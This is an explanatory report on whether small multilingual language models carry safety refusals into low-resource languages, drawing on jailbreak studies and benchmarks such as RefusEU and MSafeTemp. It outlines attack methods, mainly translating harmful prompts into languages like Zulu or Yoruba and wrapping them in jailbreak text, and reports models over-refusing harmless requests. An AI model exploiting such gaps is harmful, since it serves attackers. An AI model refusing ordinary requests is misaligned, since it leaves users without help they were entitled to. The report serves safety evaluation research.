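# Model size and the spread of safety training across languages

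## What does it mean for safety training to spread across languages?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a terrorist attack. They do most of this training in English, though the models also read and write dozens of other languages. A refusal learned in English usually carries over to Italian or Chinese, but less well to Bengali, and in some models hardly at all to Zulu. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when behaviour learned in one language appears in another that had little or no such training.

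Small models are the ones people can run on their own phones and laptops. It would be useful to know whether they transfer refusals across languages less reliably than large models, and if so, whether their size is the reason.

### How a multilingual model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network, usually billions of them) to improve its predictions. The web has far more text in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to pretrain most models. A language with more than 1% of the archive counts as high-resource, one with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and one with less than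 0.1% as low-resource. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages are low-resource.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, a much shorter stage that produces most of the model's refusals. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with the desired answers, which are refusals when the prompts are harmful. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents RefusEU, a dataset of more than 4,000 such pairs in each of 12 European languages. In every pair, the better answer refuses a harmful request and the worse one goes along with it.

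A dataset like that is unusual. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a review for policymakers, describes the data for both kinds of post-training as almost entirely focused on English. So the model learns its languages in one stage and learns to refuse in another, and the second stage covers far fewer languages.

Deng and colleagues, for example, asked ChatGPT in four languages how to hide self-harm from other people. The model declined in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili, which have much less text on the web.

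A consistent model would refuse the harmful request in all four languages, preferably in words the person asking can read, and would still answer harmless questions. Someone who asks in Swahili how to clean and bandage a cut should get the same help as someone who asks in English. A model that refuses both Swahili questions has not learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) test for this with matched prompts in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They remove the harmful words from a request, translate the remaining template, and fill the blanks once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones, so that the two versions differ only in those terms.

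### Measuring the difference

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. Lower is safer. Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. The language gap is a subtraction:

language gap = ASR in low-resource languages − ASR in high-resource languages

The table below shows invented results for three imaginary models. Each model receives the same 100 harmful prompts in two high-resource languages (English and Spanish) and two low-resource languages (Swahili and Zulu), plus a set of harmless prompts.

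| | English ASR | Spanish ASR | Swahili ASR | Zulu ASR | High-resource average | Low-resource average | Language gap | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3% | 18% | 15 points | 5% |
| Model B | 24% | 26% | 27% | 31% | 25% | 29% | 4 points | 4% |
| Model C | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 points | 60% |

A language gap means little without the attack success rate (ASR) in each language and the over-refusal rate. Model A has the largest gap but is safer than Model B in every language. Model B has a smaller gap mainly because it is unsafe in all of them. Model C has no gap because it refuses nearly everything, including most of the harmless prompts.

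Real models can look a good deal like Model C. Neuwinger and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, in 60 languages. It gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful prompts, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. (Their human raters thought some of the "harmless" prompts still read as harmful, so the true figure may be lower.)

The same model shows why some researchers also report language consistency, the share of answers given in the language of the prompt. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani found that GPT-OSS-20B almost always refuses with one fixed English sentence, whichever European language the user writes in. This is excellent by ASR, but a Latvian speaker who knows no English can't read the reply.

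"Low-resource" has no agreed meaning, so gaps reported in different studies can't be compared directly. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource and Arabic as medium, while another 2023 study, described below, classes Bengali as medium and Arabic as high. RefusEU counts Polish and Czech as low-resource because it compares them with English and German.

### How the gap came to light

Two groups published the finding in October 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from a standard English test set into twelve languages, gave them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. People then labeled each answer as compliant, a refusal, or unclear.

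GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu, and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of four low-resource languages. That figure is appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for a typical Zulu speaker. The same measure was 22% for medium-resource languages and 11% for high-resource ones.

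A low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety training in a language that the model barely handles. In Hmong, only 29% of the attacks succeeded, a much lower rate than in Zulu, but GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests. Two thirds of its answers were unclear, often because it just named the language or translated the request into English.

Machine translation is an obvious weak point in this design, since a clumsy translation can change what a prompt asks for. Deng and colleagues avoided it in their main experiment by having native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. The rates were much lower than Yong and colleagues had found, but the pattern was the same:

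| | High-resource | Low-resource | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.34% | 14.92% | 10.58 points |
| GPT-4 | 3.60% | 10.16% | 6.56 points |

The high-resource average excludes English, in which both models gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time. The percentage-point gap between low-resource and high-resource languages was more than a third smaller for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT. The ratio fell less. ChatGPT gave about 3.4 times as many harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and GPT-4 gave about 2.8 times as many. Bengali was far worse than the averages suggest, at 28% for ChatGPT and 13% for GPT-4.

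Neither group could say why this happened. OpenAI had not published how it trained these models, and Yong and colleagues said they had shown how the attack works, not what causes it. Their best guess was "mismatched generalization", a term from earlier work on jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety training). In this case, it would mean that the model's abilities extended to languages its safety training did not reach, so that GPT-4 could give harmful answers in Zulu.

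Three years later, the gap persists in some models but not in others. Neuwinger and colleagues produced translated variants of 200 harmful English prompts. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no harmful answers to the English originals but gave them to 13.7% of the translated variants. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% on both. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the English originals and only 5.3% of the translated variants. Safety training usually works best in English, but this has to be checked for each model.

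### Safety data is still mostly English

The supply of data has changed slowly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that a 2025 survey by Yong and others, which covered nearly 300 publications, found a persistent and growing imbalance between English and other languages in safety research. An earlier review of 144 safety datasets found that 113 (78.5%) were only in English.

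Even safety research that looks beyond English mostly covers other languages with plentiful digital resources. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies from 2021 to 2025 and placed the languages in their datasets on a six-class scale of digital resources. Of the datasets, 89.7% included at least one language from the top class and only 7.7% included one from the bottom class. Chinese, French and Italian appeared most often. Most of the studies only measured safety problems, while 11 proposed ways to address them.

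This is partly because the data is difficult to make. Native speakers who will write harmful prompts in a small language are expensive and hard to find. Developers could have a language model write or translate the prompts, but Neuwinger and colleagues point out that a well-trained model often refuses to. Ordinary machine translation doesn't refuse, but Peppin and colleagues warn that a translated prompt can lose its harmful intent or turn into nonsense. Training on such prompts teaches a model to refuse nonsense, and passing a test made of them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

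### Why small models matter here

"Small" here means up to about 9 billion parameters and "large" about 27 billion or more, with mid-sized models in between. Size matters first because the parameters have to fit in a device's memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB. Phones typically have 6 to 12 GB, according to *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 232 papers on running multilingual models on modest hardware. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, but a 70-billion-parameter model still won't fit on a cheap phone.

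People can still use a large model on a phone over the internet, but that works less well in many of the places where people speak low-resource languages. Miranda and colleagues count 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 of which are low-income or lower-middle-income. Papua New Guinea, Nigeria and Chad have great linguistic diversity and some of the lowest rates of internet use. For many people there, a model that runs offline on a cheap device may be the only one they can rely on.

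Developers have started to build for these users. Google's Gemma 3n covers 140 languages with 2 billion parameters, and Tiny Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, covers 70 with 3.35 billion. Tiny Aya is open-weight, meaning Cohere publishes the parameters so anyone can run or retrain it. Cohere (2026) reports that outside teams have used it to build tools for phones and offline use. Some of those teams found that its safety behaviour changed dramatically when a prompt mixed languages.

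Another reason to care about refusals in small models is that the refusals learned in training may be the only defence. A company that serves a model from its own computers can put a separate filter in front of it and fix the filter when something gets through, but a model downloaded to a phone may have no such filter. This is a reason to test small models most carefully, yet the smallest get little attention. Only 18% of the studies in the review by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues looked at models with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

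### Two explanations

If a small model does refuse less consistently across languages than a large one, one explanation is its limited capacity, which is how much a model with a given number of parameters can learn and store. All of a model's languages share the same parameters, so each added language leaves less capacity for the others. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. On this account, a small model has enough capacity to recognise a harmful request in English and a few other major languages, but not enough to connect the Swahili version to the same refusal.

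The other explanation is limited safety training. The small model was trained on few or no refusals in Swahili, and its developer may also have put less work into its safety than into the safety of a larger model in the same family. The small model's size would then have little to do with the problem.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If capacity is the limit, a larger model with the same training should show a smaller gap, and adding Swahili refusals to the small model should help only by making something else worse, perhaps its performance in other languages or the general quality of its answers. If safety training is the limit, adding the refusals should close most of the gap at any size and do little harm elsewhere. Both explanations could be partly true. Comparisons of finished models rarely separate them, because a developer's 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter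 versions can differ in data and tuning as well as size.

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues note that small models fine-tuned for one language are often safer than larger multilingual ones. This result could support either the training explanation or the capacity explanation. The smaller models are safer despite their size, which seems to favour the training explanation, but they can also devote more of their parameters to that one language, which fits the capacity explanation.

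## Do small models refuse less consistently across languages than large ones?

Usually they do. In the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, the smaller model gives more harmful answers outside English than the larger one, and the difference is large for Llama. In the Apertus family, the smaller model gives fewer. Two large models of about the same size from different developers can also differ by more than 10 percentage points, so parameter count alone does not reliably predict how consistently a model refuses across languages.

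### Llama and Qwen in 12 European languages

The best evidence that size matters comes from RefusEU, which includes a test set as well as training pairs. Krasnodębska and colleagues had a language model write each harmful question directly in the target language, based on a given crime and a style such as youth slang, role play or bad spelling. They kept a question only if two guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe) marked it unsafe. The test has 1,400 questions in each of 12 languages, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. The same two guard models judged the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini settled their disagreements.

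The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource average covers the four other languages in the table plus Slovak and Lithuanian.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 3.29% | 6.71% | 3.07% |
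| High-resource average | 2.02% | 1.61% | 6.40% | 2.59% |
| Polish | 2.25% | 3.29% | 5.21% | 1.43% |
| Czech | 12.95% | 2.79% | 11.79% | 3.57% |
| Slovenian | 33.65% | 7.43% | 23.36% | 5.14% |
| Latvian | 34.55% | 5.64% | 20.71% | 4.43% |
| Low-resource average | 18.49% | 4.42% | 16.73% | 3.81% |
| Language gap | 16.47 points | 2.81 points | 10.33 points | 1.22 points |

The two Llama models are about equally safe in the high-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model's attack success rate (ASR) is more than four times as high, and its language gap is nearly six times as large. In Slovenian and Latvian, the 8B model gives a harmful answer to about one request in three.

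Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern over a much smaller increase in size, from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. The 14B model has a smaller gap than the 70B Llama, so closing the gap doesn't require 70 billion parameters, at least for these languages.

(The paper's figures don't fully agree with each other. Its appendix gives the 8B Llama an ASR of 13.21% in Polish, for example, which would fit better with its results in Czech and Slovak. Averaging the appendix's figures language by language gives gaps of about 19.5 and 2.8 points for Llama and 10.9 and 0.9 points for Qwen, so the conclusion survives.)

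The prompts differ between languages, and the Slovenian questions may happen to draw out more harmful answers than the English ones. This could inflate both models' gaps between the two languages, but it can't explain why the 8B Llama does worse than the 70B on the same Slovenian questions.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested versions of both Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusals. In these versions, the gap between high-resource and low-resource prompts nearly disappeared. The 8B model gave harmful answers to 59.8% of the high-resource prompts and 59.0% of the low-resource ones, and the 70B model to 67.2% and 68.7%. This suggests that the low-resource prompts aren't more effective on average, and that the ordinary 8B model has a gap because it fails to refuse more of them.

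The English results are harder to explain, because the 8B Llama is safer than the 70B, with an ASR of 0.60% against 3.29%. If both models had received equally effective safety training and the 8B only lacked the capacity to spread it to other languages, the 8B should be no safer than the 70B in English. Meta may have tuned them differently. The 70B may also be better at following the role-play and slang in the prompts, which would make it easier to attack in a language it handles very well.

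The gap between high- and low-resource languages narrows less with model size in general knowledge than in ASR. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages, the 8B Llama scores 57.3% in the high-resource languages and 47.7% in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian, the three low-resource languages the test covers. The 70B scores 76.7% and 69.0%, so the gap shrinks from 9.6 points to 7.8. For the same three low-resource languages, the gap in ASR falls from 8.2 points to 2.1.

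This could mean that refusing takes only a rough understanding of the request, which the 70B model has in Lithuanian and the 8B model often lacks. Or it could mean that Meta's safety training covered more languages, or worked better, in the 70B. The test scores fit both explanations.

Comparing models by size can easily mislead, as a third pair shows. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, has a language gap of 11.2 points, while the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small has a gap of 4.2. But ASR in English also falls from 37.6% to 5.4%. Nemo's refusals were weak in every language, including English, for which safety data is easiest to get. The version numbers date Nemo to July 2024 and Small to January 2025, and Mistral probably put more work into safety in between.

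Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran the 8B Llama on two public tests of toxic output. On RTP-LX, its ASR was 2.8% in high-resource languages and 8.8% in low-resource ones. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, a 2024 dataset that covers only two of the low-resource languages, Polish and Czech, the figures were 5.9% and 11.5%. The small model's gap therefore also appears outside RefusEU, although it is smaller on these tests. They did not run the 70B on either test, so these results don't show whether the gap depends on model size.

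### More families, in 60 languages

RefusEU covers only European languages and doesn't measure over-refusal. MSafeTemp, the template-based benchmark from Neuwinger and colleagues, addresses both gaps. Its main part expands 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, into prompts in 60 languages. Each model in the main panel answered about 174,000 translated harmful prompts and 30,000 harmless ones, and a guard model from OpenAI judged the answers.

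The next table compares the small and large models of three families. The English and translated prompts come from the same templates.

| | English ASR | Translated ASR | Difference | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 15.9% | +6.0 points | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | −2.7 points | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.3% | 21.5% | +20.2 points | 2.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | +13.5 points | 4.6% |
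| Apertus 8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | +3.3 points | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | +7.7 points | 5.3% |

The "difference" column compares translated prompts with English ones, so it is not the same as the language gap between low-resource and high-resource languages.

The Llama and Olmo results are consistent with the RefusEU result. The larger Llama no longer does worse outside English, while the larger Olmo still does much worse, though the gap is smaller than for the 7B. Olmo 3 7B may be the clearest case of an English-only evaluation being misleading. Its attack success rate in English is 1.3%, so someone who tested it only in English would conclude that it was very safe.

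Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, is the exception. The 70B model is slightly safer than the 8B in English but less safe in translation. The 95% confidence intervals for translated prompts overlap a little (8.4% to 11.9% for the 8B, 11.1% to 15.1% for the 70B), so this result alone would be weak evidence. But when Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test in 44 languages with prompts from a second source, WildGuardMix, the attack success rate was 10.5% for the 8B and 14.2% for the 70B, and the intervals didn't overlap.

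Apertus 70B's extra failures occur in languages that have a fair amount of text on the web. In Hungarian its ASR is 24.0%, against 10.4% for the 8B. In Croatian it is 21.5% against 11.2%, and in Polish 19.5% against 11.3%. In five languages of sub-Saharan Africa (Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu), which generally have much less text, the two models are level, with averages of 10.4% and 10.0%. A shortage of training text would not produce this pattern, and the 70B's higher ASR in Hungarian is probably not due to a lack of capacity for Hungarian.

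In all three comparisons, the model with the lower translated ASR also refuses more harmless requests. Part of each difference is therefore probably a general readiness to refuse, rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. That can't explain all of the Llama difference, because the 70B's ASR is 10.6 points lower and its over-refusal rate is only 3.2 points higher. For Apertus, it isn't obvious which model is better, because the 70B's rate of harmful answers is 2.9 points higher but its over-refusal rate is 4.9 points lower.

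The results also depend on which model judges the answers. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge a sample of 5,000 answers. Agreement on which answers were harmful was only moderate, mostly because the original judge was stricter about partial or ambiguous answers. For Apertus 8B on HarmBench, the estimated difference between translated and English prompts was +4.1 points with the original judge, +3.5 with one alternative and −1.6 with the other. A 10-point difference between models is therefore more reliable than a 3-point difference.

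#### Prompts with local details

Apertus 70B does beat the 8B on one kind of prompt, the localized prompts in the HarmBench part of MSafeTemp. These roughly 9,500 prompts mention real groups, institutions or events from the place where people speak the language. For example, one HarmBench request asks for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. A generic German version asks for a message urging local football fans to harass a referee. The localized version asks for one urging the Identitarian Movement, a far-right group, to harass naturalised citizens. Olmo 3 7B refused all five generic German versions but wrote the localized message.

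Apertus 8B gives harmful answers to 12.2% of the localized HarmBench prompts, and Apertus 70B to 6.0%. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared localized and translated versions of the same templates, language by language, localization raised the 8B's attack success rate (ASR) by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the 70B's by 7.2. Localization similarly raised ASR by 5.4 points in Olmo 7B and lowered it by 1.6 in Olmo 32B.

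This may not be a real effect of capacity. Localization also lowered the ASR of Apertus 8B on the WildGuardMix prompts, and it lowered the smaller Llama's ASR on HarmBench by 2.8 points, about as much as the larger one's. A capacity effect is plausible because a model has to know what the Identitarian Movement is to see what is wrong with the request, and a larger model can store more such facts.

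A further experiment makes the local names look less important. Localized prompts normally differ from generic ones in wording as well as names, so Neuwinger and colleagues tested a version in 12 languages that changed only the names. Apertus 8B had an ASR of 13.1% with local names and 11.2% with generic ones, and Olmo 3.1 32B had 13.3% and 14.0%. Changing the names affected which requests succeeded more than it affected how many succeeded. The experiment did not include Apertus 70B, so the reason for that model's better result on localized prompts remains unclear.

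#### Prompts with jailbreaks

The most uniform comparison, by Neuwinger and colleagues, uses harder prompts and gives every model the same 17,400 of them in 58 languages. Each prompt puts a localized harmful request inside a jailbreak wrapper, a ready-made text designed to stop a model from refusing. They also wrapped harmless requests in the same way to measure over-refusal.

| | ASR, small | ASR, large | Over-refusal, small | Over-refusal, large |
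|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (3.1 8B, 3.3 70B) | 24.6% | 10.3% | 8.2% | 26.6% |
| Olmo (3 7B, 3.1 32B) | 22.3% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B, 27B) | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 34.1% | 31.1% |
| Apertus (8B, 70B) | 31.8% | 30.9% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

The large model has the lower attack success rate (ASR) in every family, but the difference is negligible for Apertus. About 40% of Apertus 70B's answers hit the length limit, which makes its figures less reliable. The larger Llama's ASR is less than half the smaller one's, but its over-refusal rate is three times as high. The small Qwen3.5 model's ASR is already very low, but the model refuses a third of the harmless prompts.

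In the table, ASR varies more between developers than between model sizes. It ranges from 0.8% to 31.8% for the four small models and from under 0.1% to 30.9% for the four large ones. Qwen3.5 9B has a much lower ASR than the large Llama, Olmo and Apertus models, two of which have nearly eight times as many parameters.

### Same size, different results

If training explains most of these differences, models of about the same size should differ a lot when their training differs. Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo 3.1 32B do, with ASRs of 0.4% and 13.7% on translated HarmBench prompts. That difference is larger than the one between the small and large model in any of the three families tested on the same prompts. Qwen is not just refusing more often, since the two models have similar over-refusal rates of 3.5% and 4.6%. On the WildGuardMix prompts, however, Qwen does look more cautious, with 17.0% over-refusal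 against Olmo's 6.1%.

Models of similar size from different developers differ in nearly everything else. The two versions of Apertus 8B allow a closer comparison. From the original to version 1.5, the attack success rate on translated HarmBench prompts fell from 10.1% to 1.9% with no increase in parameters. The new rate is lower than that of the 70B models of either Apertus or Llama. Over-refusal rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The new version clearly learned to refuse more, and some of the improvement came with more refusals of harmless questions.

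The average hides differences between languages, but Neuwinger and colleagues publish results for each one, so we can calculate a language gap. The table below compares RefusEU's five non-English high-resource languages with the five African languages mentioned earlier.

| | Five Western European languages | Five African languages | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
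| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.7% | 9.5% | 8.8 points |
| Apertus 70B | 9.2% | 10.4% | 1.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 10.9% | 9.3 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5 points |

Version 1.5 of Apertus 8B is more than ten times safer than its predecessor in the European languages but hardly any safer in the African ones. In Yoruba, its ASR rose from 9.6% to 15.5%. The new version is much quicker to refuse, but mostly not in the languages with the least text. Its over-refusal rate averages 25.1%, but is 3.1% in Yoruba, 0.6% in Zulu and zero in Hausa.

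The capacity explanation predicts this for a small model, and the training explanation predicts it for any model with few refusals in Yoruba. A 70B version of Apertus 1.5 with the same post-training would help distinguish the two explanations, but the panel doesn't include one.

Size alone doesn't seem to be enough to make refusals consistent across languages. Llama 3.3 70B has a gap of 9.3 points in this table, although the 70B version of Llama 3.1 had a gap of only 2.8 on RefusEU. The tests and model versions differ, but the most likely reason is the choice of languages. Slovenian and Latvian have a good deal of text despite having few speakers, while Yoruba and Hausa have little text despite having tens of millions of speakers. A larger model may extend refusals to more languages but still not to those with the least text. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B do better than Llama 3.3 70B with less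 than half as many parameters.

#### M-ALERT

In the largest survey of models, *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) also found that instruction tuning (SFT and similar post-training) improved safety, and that safety was less strongly correlated with model size. They tested about 40 models on M-ALERT, a benchmark with 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They translated the prompts from an English test set with several translation systems and kept the best version of each. A guard model judged the answers.

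Among the ten models that Friedrich and colleagues examined most closely, a small one, Gemma 2 9B, came nearest to their standard for a safe model, which is to give safe answers at least 99% of the time in every language. It reached 99% in Spanish, French and Italian. Another small model, Cohere's Aya 23 8B, gave safe answers only 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the language, while the 32-billion-parameter QwQ stayed between 97% and 98.3%.

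On the same benchmark, Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to Italian requests for help with tax crimes only 68% of the time, compared with 97% in Spanish and 99% in French. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers in Italian 99.7% of the time, so Meta had fixed the problem, deliberately or not, without making the model larger.

M-ALERT provides little evidence about the languages where the gap is largest, because all five of its languages are high-resource. A small model may have enough capacity to refuse well in Italian but not in Yoruba. The weak correlation with size also concerns how safe models are overall, not how consistently they refuse across languages.

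### What else changes with size

Small and large models can differ in at least four ways besides parameter count, and each of these differences could produce a language gap by itself.

- **Training text.** The small model may see fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) in pretraining. If it has read less Latvian than the large model, it may do worse in Latvian for lack of practice, whatever its capacity.
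- **The share of each language.** Two models can read the same amount of text in a different mix. A developer might give a small model more English to keep its main language strong, and this would widen the gap.
- **Post-training.** The large model is often the flagship, so it may get more safety data, more languages and more rounds of testing. The English results give some hint of this. When ASR in English differs a lot between two models, as it does for the Mistral pair, their safety training probably differed too.
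- **Release date.** Safety data and methods improve, and a model released six months later benefits from this at any size. Apertus 8B and Llama 8B both changed a great deal between versions.

The comparisons differ in how well they isolate the effect of model size. Those of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on RefusEU and of Apertus on MSafeTemp each use two sizes from the same release. This removes most of the effect of release date, but the two sizes may still differ in training text or post-training. In the Llama and Olmo pairs on MSafeTemp, the large model is a later version, so release date isn't controlled either. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested the small and large models in these pairs in separate runs. M-ALERT's correlation is calculated across models that differ in developer, release date and size.

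Outsiders can only partly separate the effect of size from differences in safety training. Apertus and Olmo are fully open, so anyone can inspect their training data and code as well as their parameters. Llama, Qwen and Gemma are only open-weight. The strongest evidence for an effect of size comes from Llama, but nobody outside Meta can check whether the 8B and the 70B got the same safety training.

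There are also very few independent comparisons. Hundreds of thousands of prompts give a precise estimate for one pair of models, but they can't show whether another pair would behave the same way. Across RefusEU and the translated part of MSafeTemp, the smaller model did worse outside English in four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Olmo) and better in one (Apertus). If size made no difference and the two models in each family were equally likely to do worse, the smaller one would do worse in at least four of the five families about 19% of the time. The Llama and Qwen gaps are large enough to make chance less plausible than that, but they don't show whether capacity or training caused them.

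The most helpful comparison would be between two models of different sizes with the same safety training. None of the comparisons of released models meets this condition. Krasnodębska and colleagues came closer. They took versions of Llama 8B and 70B that had been stripped of refusal and used the same data to train both to refuse again.

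## Can a small model look safe because it does not understand the request?

Attack success rate (ASR) counts a nonsense reply to a harmful Yoruba request the same as a refusal from a model that understood the request. Small models tend to handle fewer languages well, so ASR can make them look safer than large models in languages where the small models rarely refuse.

A low attack success rate (ASR) can have three causes. The model may recognise harmful requests and refuse them, which is what most readers assume. It may fail to understand them, in which case a small model looks safer the worse it is at the language. Or it may refuse nearly everything, which makes it look safer than a model that answers harmless questions and occasionally answers a harmful one.

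### Low scores in Swahili

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, translated 70 harmful questions into six languages and put them to 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The 35 models that officially support only English have an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 51% in English, 27% in Italian and 6% in Swahili. One of them, StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat, gave harmful answers to 76% of the questions in English and to none in Swahili.

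Models that comply with half of harmful requests in English are unlikely to have learned to refuse them in Swahili. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rate of harmful answers in Swahili to a "capability deficit", meaning that the models can't write Swahili coherently enough to give a harmful answer. They warn against treating the low rate as evidence of safety. They think the models do better in Italian, which isn't officially supported, because they picked some up in pretraining.

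This is an interpretation, since ASR alone can't show why an attack failed. Gemma 3 1B, which belongs to a family that supports more than 140 languages, also had an ASR of 0% in Swahili. It may have refused the requests or failed to understand them.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had native speakers read the answers. They assembled 400 harmful prompts in English, more than half of them new and about Nigerian situations. A native speaker translated the prompts into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English, and a linguist corrected Google's Yoruba translations.

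Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. A third person settled disagreements. The rates below come from a 30% sample, or about 120 answers per model and language, so differences of a few points mean little.

| | English: refused | Yoruba: refused | Yoruba: understood | Yoruba: ASR | Pidgin: refused | Pidgin: understood | Pidgin: ASR |
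|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 8% | 11% | 8% | 50% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 31% | 31% | 36% | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 27% | 87% | 28% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 28% | 25% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1% | 72% | 41% | 37% | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 92% | 6% | 67% | 98% | 12% |

Neither Llama model refused any Yoruba prompts, but the 8B had a much lower attack success rate (ASR) than the 70B, at 11% against 31%. This is probably because the 8B understood so little. Some of its answers repeated the prompt word for word. In Pidgin, which both models understand better, the 8B had the higher ASR, at 46% against 31%. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the language tested.

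A large model can also look safe because it does not understand the request. Qwen3 32B understood 99% of the English prompts but only 8% of the Yoruba ones, so its Yoruba ASR of 1% is no evidence of safety. Training on a language doesn't ensure that a model understands it either. Cohere trained Aya 101 on Yoruba, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception. It understood nearly all the Yoruba prompts and refused more than half of them, so its low ASR is at least partly due to real refusals. This shows that refusals can carry over to Yoruba. However, Google has not published the model's size, and Anyanwu and colleagues could not tell which training choices were responsible.

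The comprehension scores are rough. According to them, GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the prompts in English and 72% in Yoruba, which can't be right. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the raters may have counted short refusals as a lack of understanding. They also judged harm and comprehension separately, so an answer could count as harmful without showing comprehension. Dividing a model's ASR by its comprehension rate therefore doesn't give its ASR on the prompts it understood.

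### Harm on the requests that models understand

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested comprehension separately by asking ten models to summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (three small and one mid-sized) recovered the goal of 99.2% of the English requests. In Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, they recovered only 10.0% to 48.4%, depending on the language, while two large open-weight models and four commercial ones recovered 60.1% to 94.7%.

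In the main experiment, each request came with the address of a web page containing harmful instructions, and the model could fetch the page before it answered. The next table shows how often the answer was harmful when the model fetched the page.

| | English | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3–14B models | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| 27–31B models | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Commercial models | 46.5% | 60.7% |

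The smaller models have the highest rate in English and the lowest in the other four languages. Nawal and colleagues estimate that refusals stayed near 25% of the smaller models' answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

They then split the requests by whether the model had understood the translated version, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. On the understood requests, the smaller models gave harmful answers 67.9% of the time in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. On the others, the rate fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. So the smaller models' apparent improvement comes from requests they didn't understand. (The rate probably stayed above half because the English page already contained the harmful instructions.)

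The smaller models also fetched the page more often in the lower-resource languages (92.1% of the time) than in English (61.7%), which raised the total number of harmful answers in Swahili and Haitian Creole. The three groups differ in training as well as size, so the experiment doesn't show that size causes the difference in comprehension.

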